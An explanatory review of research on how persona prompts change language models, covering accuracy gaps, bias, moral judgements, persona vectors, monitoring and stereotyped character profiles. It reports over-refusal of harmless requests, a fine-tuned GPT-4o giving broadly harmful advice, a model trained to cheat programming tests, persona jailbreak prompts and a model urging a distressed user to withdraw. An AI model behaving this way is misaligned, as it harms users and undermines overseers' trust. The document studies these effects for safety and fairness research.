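The researchers added a line to ChatGPT-3.5's persona instruction telling the model not to refuse, to avoid stereotypical assumptions about the role, or to treat the role's competence as equal to any human's. They tried several phrasings of each instruction on two pairs of personas, and even the best phrasings had little or no effect. The equal-competence instruction widened the gap between the atheist and the religious person.

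Giving the persona relevant expertise worked much better. A model did far better on history questions as "a physically disabled historian" than as "a physically disabled person". But this only works if the developer knows the subject in advance, which is rarely possible for a chatbot that may discuss anything. A general instruction to assume expertise in the subject was less effective.

The expertise probably helped by cancelling the assumption of ignorance, since later work suggests that expert personas add little knowledge. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that they did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while personas such as a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. Prompting may also work better on stronger models. In *Principled Personas* (2025), attempts to stop irrelevant persona details from affecting answers helped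 the most capable models but often failed with smaller ones.

### How many questions make a gap credible

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions under two personas. As an able-bodied person it gets 140 right (70%), and as a disabled person 128 (64%). The gap is 12 questions, or 6 percentage points. If each persona had answered a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be

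√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047

The usual 95% margin of error is about twice this, or 9 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Getting the margin below 6 points would take about 470 questions per persona.

Because the questions are the same for both personas, it is better to compare the answers one by one. Questions with the same result under both personas don't help measure the difference between them. Suppose the model got 20 questions right only as the able-bodied person and 8 right only as the disabled person. If the persona had no effect, each of these 28 questions would be equally likely to favor either persona. In 28 tosses, a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 only about 4% of the time, so the gap is fairly credible.

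If the numbers were 40 and 28 instead, the gap would still be 12 questions, but chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. With this much disagreement between the personas, a 6-point gap needs about 360 questions to pass the usual 5% test, compared with about 150 in the first case. An 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size requires roughly twice as many. Running the same 200 questions nine times makes each answer more reliable but doesn't increase the number of questions.

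Testing many personas on many datasets creates another problem. Gupta and colleagues count a persona as showing bias if its score is significantly lower on at least one of the 24 datasets. By this measure, 80% of personas showed bias in the older version of ChatGPT-3.5, 100% in the newer one and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. If a test wrongly reports a drop 2.5% of the time, a persona with no effect at all still has a good chance of one false drop in 24 independent tests:

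1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 0.46

A stricter test would produce fewer false drops, but the 42% for GPT-4-Turbo is weak evidence by itself. ChatGPT-3.5 did worse almost everywhere with the disabled persona, which chance cannot explain.

A statistically sound gap between personas can still depend on the prompt. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on five small open models in 48 set-ups, which combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three levels of randomness. The best and worst personas differed between a stable set-up and an unstable one. The question format had the most influence, and the type of persona made little difference to how unstable the results were. They conclude that a gap in one set-up is not enough to show that a model has a particular bias.

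It also helps to include personas unrelated to any social group. In *Principled Personas*, irrelevant details such as names or colours often made models less accurate, including the largest ones tested. If adding a made-up first name lowers a model's accuracy by three points and adding a religion lowers it by four, most of the four-point drop has little to do with religion.

### Newer models

The strongest models of late 2025 no longer show the large persona-related drops in exam accuracy seen in 2023. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) assigned 15 personas from different social classes to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave them 28 maths questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly under every persona. The questions were too easy to reveal a small effect, but a drop of 35% would have been visible.

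Claude scored 95% when given personas of low social status and 91% when given personas of high status, a difference of about one question in 28. In a larger test with 45 personas and 54 questions, the low-status personas again scored higher, the reverse of the pattern among real students. Suresh suggests that Claude's training against stereotypes may have overcompensated.

Suresh treats GPT-5's perfect scores as a failure because a simulated population in which everyone is excellent at maths is unrealistic. But people using a tutor or assistant need the same accuracy whichever persona it is given. A developer who wants a character to make believable mistakes should specify the character's schooling rather than leave the model to infer it from a social group.

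A more recent test of knowledge about the Igbo people of Nigeria, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), had similar results. The accuracy of frontier models varied by at most 0.8 points between demographic personas. Results for other models were mixed. The small Llama 3.1 8B gained about 10 points on average with a persona, while Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy.

Larger effects appear when a model has to carry out a task in several steps. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested three models on a card game, household chores in a simulated home, online shopping, databases and operating-system commands. The card game showed the biggest changes:

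| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues' table is better evidence that personas make these models unreliable at the game than that the models share a prejudice. The researchers see social stereotypes in some of their results, and DeepSeek's scores seem to support this, since the white persona did best and the African one worst. But the white persona did worst in Qwen, and the American persona did worst in GPT-4o-mini. Even within DeepSeek, the Black and African personas scored 20 points apart. The scores come without margins of error, and the baseline left out the whole exchange that set the persona, so part of the drop in scores may come from the extra text.

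Effects on the other tasks were smaller and sometimes positive. Scores on the database and operating-system tasks mostly changed by 2 to 5 points. In the simulated home, DeepSeek did slightly better under most of the racial and regional personas. All the household scores for these personas are multiples of 2%, which suggests there were 50 tasks. A 4-point change would then be a difference of only two tasks.

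### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request because of the persona is another form of unequal treatment. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) counted such false refusals in 16 open models with 15 personas. The models had to judge how offensive or polite a text was, or whether one sentence followed from another.

Refusals were rare in the logic task (1.4% on average) and much more common when models had to rate offensiveness (14.7%). When rating offensiveness, the older Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with a persona, but also about 75% of the time without one. Among the newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B almost never refused, but Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate rose from nearly zero to 13% when it had a persona.

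Across models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the white persona and 4.3% for the male persona. The high rate for the white persona suggests that any mention of race can trigger the safeguards. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the influence of personas, because the choice of model and task matters more.

### Characters who discriminate against others

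In the experiments on accuracy and refusals, a model treats the persona's own group as less able or more sensitive. A model playing a character can also treat other people unfairly. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasLens, a system that tests for this. The team later extended the work to ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

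The system first has GPT-4o list 50 roles for each of 11 attributes, such as occupation, religion and age. GPT-4o then writes 60 questions for each of the 550 roles to draw out that role's prejudices. A third are yes/no questions, a third offer a choice between groups, and a third ask for an explanation. After removing faulty questions, the researchers had 32,864.

One question was whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs, and the models could also decline to choose. Without a role, both GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B declined. When told to suppose they were an architect, GPT-4o-mini picked the Asian architects and Llama picked the European ones.

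Each model answered every question three times, and its answer counted as biased if at least two of the three attempts were biased. The unbiased answer is always "no" for yes/no questions and always the last option for choice questions, so a simple rule can score both. Explanations are harder to score because a good answer has to reject a biased premise. For example, a model playing a police officer might be asked why people with tattoos are often involved in gangs. Three GPT-4o-mini judges voted on each explanation.

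Two specialists in software fairness checked random samples, and a third settled their disagreements. Their labels matched the expected answers for 94.6% of the yes/no questions and 94.4% of the choice questions, but the specialists agreed with the LLM judges on only 80.7% of the explanations. The judges missed few biased answers (2.6%), so most of the disagreements were false positives. At that rate, roughly a third of the flagged explanations may have been harmless. Li and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini, which served as a judge, was not among the tested models, but it appears in their results and therefore judged its own answers.

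BiasLens found 107,580 biased answers, about 33% of all the questions put to the ten models. The share ranged from 23% for GLM-4.5 to 52% for Llama-3-8B. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o for groups that were especially likely to discriminate, and then for questions that would provoke them. A model could hardly play some roles, such as religious fundamentalist groups, faithfully without showing some prejudice.

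When the researchers asked the same questions without assigning a role, the number of biased answers fell in all ten models, by 23.8% on average. The models still gave 81,497 biased answers, or about 25% of the questions. The roles therefore added about 8 percentage points to an already high rate, and most of the bias came from the models' ordinary response to leading questions. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the ten, had one of the larger declines, from 11,189 biased answers to 7,470, so roles still increased bias in 2025. In four models, though, the yes/no questions produced more biased answers without a role than with one.

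### Moral judgements under a persona

A character's moral outlook also affects how it judges people. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire under 100 personas. This standard psychological test has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Every model answered each question ten times under each persona.

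The researchers calculated two measures. Moral robustness is how consistently a model answers when the persona stays the same:

R = 1 ÷ (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

Moral susceptibility, S, is how much a model's answers differ between personas. For each question, the researchers averaged the answers under each persona and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, then averaged the result over all 30 questions. A model can be both perfectly robust and highly susceptible, for example if it always answers 4 as a judge and always answers 1 as a street artist.

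Robustness ranged widely, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had similar susceptibility (0.75 and 0.77), so changing the persona shifted their moral answers by similar amounts, but of the two, only Claude gave nearly identical answers each time. A consistent model is easier to test because a few answers show what the character will usually do, but it isn't necessarily fairer, since it will repeat a prejudiced answer just as consistently.

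Some personas had very large effects. One raised the average score for authority from 2.55 to 4.58 and for purity from 1.95 to 4.40. These shifts are not discrimination in themselves, because the questionnaire measures general principles, not how the model judges members of different groups. A novelist would also expect a strict traditionalist and a rebel to answer differently.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them decide whether posts about political groups were hate speech. In Llama-3.1-8B, the left-wing personas flagged more posts, whichever side was the target. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, personas were instead more sensitive to attacks on their own side. This bias shows up across many decisions, any one of which might look reasonable.

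## What happens inside a model when it takes on a persona

The experiments on toxicity, accuracy and moral judgement all compared what a model wrote with and without a persona. Researchers who have access to the model itself can also examine the numbers it computes as it produces a reply. These numbers partly explain why a few words in a system prompt can change the output so much, and researchers might be able to use them to detect a harmful persona before it shows in the text.

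### Finding a direction for a character trait

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Dozens of layers update this list one after another. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer activations, and treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some character traits seem to correspond to a direction in this space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the trait tends to show in the model's output.

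In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published an automatic method for finding such directions, which they call persona vectors. The method starts with opposite descriptions of a character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts it, describes a man called Alex who in one version speaks "with a quiet malice" and in the other has "a strong ethical compass". The model responds to the same set of questions under both kinds of description, and the researchers subtract one average from the other:

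v = average activations (malicious Alex) − average activations (ethical Alex)

Because both characters answer the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out, and v represents the difference between the characters. A new reply's projection, or how far its activations lie along v, then serves as a measure of the trait.

A high projection is only a correlation, since v might really track gloomy vocabulary that often accompanies malice. To test for cause, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations h while the model generates text, which they call steering:

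h ← h + αv

If v affects the trait, a positive α should make an ordinary model malicious without any persona prompt, and a negative α should make a malicious model milder. A random direction of the same length serves as a control, because any large disturbance might change the output. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen and colleagues' vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination passed the steering test and also predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's personality. However, the vectors tended to shift together and were not fully independent.

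A related method replaces activations instead of adding to them. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) tested it on patient profiles written by OLMo-7B, using diseases for which the model produced too many women. The researchers replaced the activations at the disease's name with a "male" pattern. In one profile of a patient with multiple sclerosis, a 42-year-old woman became a 45-year-old man, and little else changed. The pattern had no effect at normal strength, but at double strength or more it changed the gender in every profile.

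### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied a harmful persona that the model had not been told to adopt in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behavior "emergent misalignment".

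To see what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and nobody has to name a trait in advance. The researchers measured how active 2.1 million features were on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that affected misbehaviour most while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

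The strongest of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is also very active on prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards by having it adopt a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. In the main comparison, the increase in this feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

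The feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, so it does not control bad behaviour in general. A feature linked to sarcasm did cause factual errors, and several other features in the top ten also concerned sarcasm or fiction.

The researchers then mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehaviour became measurable at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for computer code. A model could score 0% and still be harmful, because the test had only 44 questions and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical content. In a separate experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored 0%, but the feature was more active and other tests found more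 deception. The feature therefore seems to reflect real changes that the main test missed.

### Drift from the assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday persona prompting because it used system prompts. The researchers gave 275 roles, from editor to ghost, to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with five prompts per role and 240 questions. The roles' activations differed most in how closely each role resembled the model's default character, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles.

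Steering away from the assistant persona made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its name as Qwen. After steering, it gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harm by assigning the model a role, asking it a harmless question and then asking a harmful one. The model's position on the axis during its first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant. Distance therefore shows that a model has left its default character but gives little information about which character has replaced it.

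Models can also drift from their assistant persona without being prompted to take on another. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or editing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from the world.

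This seems to conflict with the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that characters in long conversations become more like the ordinary assistant. The most recent message may explain both results, because it strongly predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis. Models move away from the assistant after emotional messages and back toward it after practical ones. When Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, for example, a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back far enough that it refused the next harmful request in half the attempts.

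Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, changes the activations only when they fall too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum in the formula is 0 and h doesn't change. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h and raises the projection to 5.

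The researchers tested capping on persona prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question with no persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama (Anthropic's own summary gives roughly 50%) without lowering their scores in maths, general knowledge, instruction-following or emotional intelligence. This result comes from the best of many settings, so it may be somewhat optimistic. After a 60% cut, a prompt that works 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time.

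None of these tests measured how well a capped model plays a character. The capped Qwen still accepted the broker's role but refused requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

### The step to a one-line persona

Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on faulty code cannot plausibly teach a model whom an evil person would invite to dinner, so the model must already have learned about such characters, and fine-tuning makes that knowledge easier to reach. The instruction "You are a nasty person" could do the same without retraining, which would explain why it affects the model's output on so many subjects. This explanation is partly an inference, because the OpenAI experiments used fine-tuning and much of the work on drift used long conversations.

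Some experiments measure the effect of short instructions. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), prompts that encouraged altruism raised the projection on an altruism vector, and prompts that encouraged self-interest lowered it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that projections rose with the level of a trait described in the system prompt.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, measured how much of a persona's total effect such directions capture. They gave models the instruction "You are a [persona]" and compared the activations with those for "You are a person". The personas changed the models' empathy scores considerably, but three directions for different components of empathy accounted for only about 3% of the squared size of the shift in activations. That is still well above the less than 0.1% that three random directions would be expected to capture,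 so the empathy directions do matter. Some of the remaining shift may have concerned style or subject matter.

The loss of accuracy under some personas may depend on a different process. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) replaced some of a persona's activations with those of a neutral persona, and the model's answers improved. The paper proposes that early layers build up information about the identity at the words that name it, and that later layers use this information when working out the answer.

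Playing a character also differs internally from writing about one. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Gemma model acting as the assistant, playing four characters and writing stories. The role-play characters kept many of the assistant's features, but the characters in stories lacked this shared set. Findings about chatbots may therefore not apply to characters in stories.

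### Summaries or mechanisms

A direction in a model's activations could summarise many separate processes without being the mechanism behind any of them. Steering partly answers this objection, because adding a persona vector to the activations changes the output. But a strong artificial change to the activations may affect the output through a process that the model doesn't normally use.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *Persona Non Grata* is a different paper from Guerra-Solano and Li's of the same name, gave models the same personalities by prompting and by steering. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when prompted to be conscientious and agreeable, but 81.8% of the time when steered towards the same traits. In this model, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the one for refusal. The activations from prompting and steering also had a cosine similarity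 of only 0.11 to 0.20 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.83 to 0.92 for two ways of prompting the same personality. In the Gemma and Qwen models, prompting was more dangerous than steering, so results from steering are a poor guide to what a persona prompt will do.

A direction can also identify a role reliably but have little effect on how fully the model expresses it. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, found stable, distinct directions for six occupations in two small models, Qwen and Llama. Steering Qwen along these directions raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same level as with a role prompt. Steering Llama raised the share by at most 7 percentage points.

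Capping is the best evidence that a direction matters under a persona prompt, because changing one component removed much of the harm. But pushing the model towards the assistant persona might also block harm that arose in some other way, so for prompted personas, these directions are better established as indicators than as causes.

### Monitoring activations or filtering text

An activation monitor could in principle detect a persona that is not evident in the text. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked questions outside a role's field, no more than 35% of the answers fully expressed the role, but the activations still indicated the right occupation for all six roles in Qwen and for five of the six in Llama. A monitor might likewise recognise a toxic persona while its answers are still polite, but the roles in this experiment were all harmless.

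OpenAI's result at 5% bad data is the strongest evidence for monitoring, but OpenAI measured changes in a whole model, averaged over many questions. Screening individual replies is harder. The toxic persona feature is most active on the words of unpleasant characters, so it would probably also flag a novelist's villain. A monitor based on distance from the assistant might flag the angel, and perhaps most stories.

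Monitoring also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. A text filter works on output from any model and checks the words that will reach the reader.

None of these studies ran a text filter and an activation monitor on the same replies. A fair comparison would set both to flag the same share of harmless replies, including villains' lines, then count how many harmful replies each catches.

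## Stereotypes in generated character profiles

When a developer asks for a profile of a Black woman or a nurse without giving other details, the model has to invent the character's looks, temperament and history. If it chooses these details in the same few ways for everyone in a group, the profiles are stereotyped, even if each one is friendly and well written. Researchers often look for such patterns by comparing the words a model uses for different groups.

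### The word comparison in *Marked Personas*

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced a version of this comparison that later audits have reused. The title refers to the linguistic concept of markedness. American texts often mention race when a person isn't white and leave it out when the person is, which makes white the unmarked default. Men are similarly the default for gender.

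In one study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote short self-portraits in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic groups with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). Each model wrote 90 profiles per group, 15 for each of six prompt wordings, for a total of 2,700 across both models.

They then looked for words that were unusually common in one group's profiles compared with the unmarked group's. For Asian women, a word had to stand out against both the profiles of white people and the profiles of men. Simple ratios would be misleading here, because a rare word can easily turn up six times in one set and once in another by chance. The researchers therefore used a log-odds statistic that takes the size of the counts into account. In the form that Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *A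 Tale of Two Identities*, a later audit, it is

z = [ln((a + p) ÷ (A − a + P − p)) − ln((b + p) ÷ (B − b + P − p))] ÷ √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

Here a is the number of times the word occurs in the group's profiles, which contain A words in total. The unmarked group's profiles contain it b times in B words, and a background collection contains it p times in P words. Adding the background counts to both groups' counts makes extreme ratios less extreme. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96.

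Suppose the profiles of Black women and those of the unmarked group each contain 10,000 words, and the background contains 20,000. "Resilience" occurs 30 times for Black women, 5 times for the unmarked group and 10 times in the background:

z = [ln(40 ÷ 29,960) − ln(15 ÷ 29,985)] ÷ √(1/40 + 1/15) ≈ 0.98 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.2

The word is clearly distinctive. If "lighthouse" occurs 6 times in the first group and once in the second, with a prior count of 2, the ratio is still six to one, but z is only 0.98 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.4, so the difference could easily be chance.

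These are some of the words that the method found:

| Group | Some distinctive words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Black woman | strength, resilience, grace, crown |
| Asian woman | petite, delicate, silky, almond-shaped |
| Middle Eastern woman | hijab, modest, flowing, intricate |
| Latina woman | vibrant, curvaceous, rhythm, curves |
| Nonbinary | gender, identity, norms, expectations |

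Someone still has to read the list of distinctive words, because not all of them are stereotypes. "An" was distinctive for Asian profiles, presumably because it comes before "Asian". With thousands of words to test, a few will pass the threshold by chance. But two other statistical methods identified many of the same words, so the main patterns don't depend on this particular formula.

### Compliments and the toxicity filter

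To find out whether people write the same way, the researchers compared the profiles with texts from an earlier study, in which Black and white Americans described themselves as they were and as they imagined they would be if they were of a given race. They counted words from published lists of stereotypes about the two groups. These words made up a higher percentage of the models' profiles than of the human texts, but the models used only the ones that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic". Words such as "criminal", "lazy" and "uneducated" were also on the lists but never appeared in the generated profiles.

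The word lists are a crude measure. For example, GPT-3.5's white profiles contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black profiles did, because it also described white men as tall and athletic. The lists also miss most of the patterns that *Marked Personas* found by comparing profiles, including the emphasis on resilience.

A toxicity filter has almost nothing to detect in such text. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), GPT-4's profiles had an average tone of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. One profile of a Black woman describes eyes that "sparkle with an unspoken strength and resilience". The description is polite, and the stereotype appears only across many profiles, which describe Black women as resilient much more often than white men. Lowering the filter's threshold would not help, because the filter would flag rude but harmless characters long before it flagged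 compliments like this one.

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. They also suspect that some of the praise in generated profiles results from attempts to reduce bias. In GPT-3.5's profiles, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Calling only women independent suggests that independence is notable in women but assumed in men. The instructions OpenAI had published for its human raters asked whether a text "denigrates a protected class", which would not catch a flattering stereotype.

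Somewhat newer models showed the same patterns. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as people with the same demographics. The models favoured words such as "heritage", "vibrant" and, for Hispanic characters, "abuela" (grandmother). Their answers centred on racial identity even when the prompt also gave an occupation, age, nationality and relationship status, whereas the human participants mostly wrote about work, family and daily life. The answers for Hispanic characters were also much more positive in tone than those from Hispanic participants, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.48 respectively.

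This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. The prompt told the model something like "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", whereas the survey asked participants to describe themselves. Mentioning race in an instruction encourages the model to write about it, and people respond the same way. In the earlier study of Americans, the texts with the most stereotypes were those in which people imagined being Black. A fairer test would ask human writers to invent the same characters.

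### Measuring caricature with CoMPosT

Groups can differ in their experiences and opinions, so a distinctive vocabulary isn't necessarily a sign of caricature. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues therefore measure both whether a simulated person differs from the default at all and whether group traits displace the topic under discussion.

Suppose GPT-4 writes 100 online comments about computers as a nonbinary person. The method compares them with 100 comments about computers written as "a person" and 100 comments written as a nonbinary person with no topic in the prompt.

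In the test for a difference, called individuation, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish comments on computers generated for a nonbinary persona from those generated for "a person". An accuracy of about 50% is no better than guessing, so there is no caricature. An accuracy near 100% means the persona reliably changes the text, though the change may be legitimate rather than a caricature.

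The test for exaggeration starts by finding the words typical of the persona and of the topic, using the same log-odds statistic as *Marked Personas*. A language model converts these words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The difference between the two averages defines an axis that runs from the topic to the persona, and every comment gets a position s on it:

exaggeration = (s_target − s_topic) ÷ (s_persona − s_topic)

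Here s_target is the average position of the comments being tested, s_topic is the average position of the comments by "a person", and s_persona is the average position of the comments without a topic. If these positions are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which means the tested comments are much closer to a general statement about being nonbinary than to an ordinary remark about computers.

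GPT-4's comments differed from the default for every persona. Exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, so a developer can reduce caricature by giving the character a specific topic.

Texts can score low on this measure and still be full of stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without a given topic, it produced an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner, along with other texts that contained gender stereotypes. This persona's scores were still among the lowest, because the formula measures how far identity displaces the topic, and a comment can mention housework while staying on topic.

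Caricature may also have effects beyond the individual character. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) places such personas in simulated social networks and argues that how the personas are constructed drives the networks' political polarisation.

### Names, interviews and other wordings

The wording of a prompt can make stereotypes more or less likely. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine types of prompt on five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They indicated race and gender with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a description ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"). They tried each of these in a direct instruction ("You are"), a request to think of such a person, and a short interview in which the character has already given these details.

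All five models used the fewest distinctive words in their self-descriptions when prompted with names and the interview format. This approach also reduced the share of Black characters described with words like "resilience" and of non-white characters described in terms of "heritage" or "culture". Larger models were not better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B used the most distinctive words, and the small OLMo-2-7B did best.

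When given a plain description of a Hispanic character, such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", the models sometimes answered in another language even though the prompts were in English. They rarely did this for other groups. With these prompts, about 99% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions of Hispanic characters were in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format.

The case for the interview format is stronger than the case for names. Both reduced stereotypes, but names may do so simply because the model doesn't recognise the group. In one example, the model turned a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname the researchers had chosen as typical of Black Americans, into a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues also had the models answer opinion surveys, where real groups do differ, and measured how far their answers were from those of actual Americans. For OLMo-2-7B,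 the best model, the average distance was 0.14 with direct descriptions and with names in every format, but 0.12 when the interview stated race and gender explicitly, a slight improvement in realism that names didn't bring.

All these prompts were part of the user's message. The effects may be different for a chatbot whose persona is in the system prompt.

### Demographic defaults

When a prompt doesn't specify race or gender, the model has to fill them in. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examined how GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium did this in more than 1.5 million profiles. They requested each profile in a new conversation, asking for someone in one of 41 occupations in the United States, and compared the results with official labour statistics.

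In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while the more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's. This would be expected from a model that repeatedly picks the most likely answer. If a developer requests 1,000 electricians one at a time, each request contains no information about the earlier profiles, so nothing prompts the model to vary the gender.

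The default did not always match the real majority. Women make up 20% of American software developers but 85% of those Gemini generated. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of real chefs. The models also distorted racial shares. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Because Black workers are a much smaller part of the workforce than white workers, the 9-point shortfall removed them almost entirely from many occupations.

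Generated profiles can include more women and still stereotype them. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found more women than men in generated profiles and biographies across occupations. But the models described women and men in different words, and many of the differences matched stereotypes. They warn that simply adding members of a group can spread stereotyped descriptions further.

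Models also infer characters' demographics from weak evidence. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and had them invent a matching person for each. The answers came from characters simulated by GPT-4o and modelled on a real group of young people, 79% of whom were women. GPT-3.5 made 91% of the new characters women and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88%, but one of the two Llama models produced only men. For every model, at most about 1% of the characters were Black, and none were Muslim or Jewish.

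The researchers then changed the answers to give each person the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of nonbinary characters rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude, but hardly changed in GPT-3.5. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models present these identities as a disorder. The models may instead have responded to unconventional attitudes, which the scale also reflects, but the result would still be a stereotype. By contrast, maximising neuroticism moderately increased the share of women in several models, which is consistent with how real people score.

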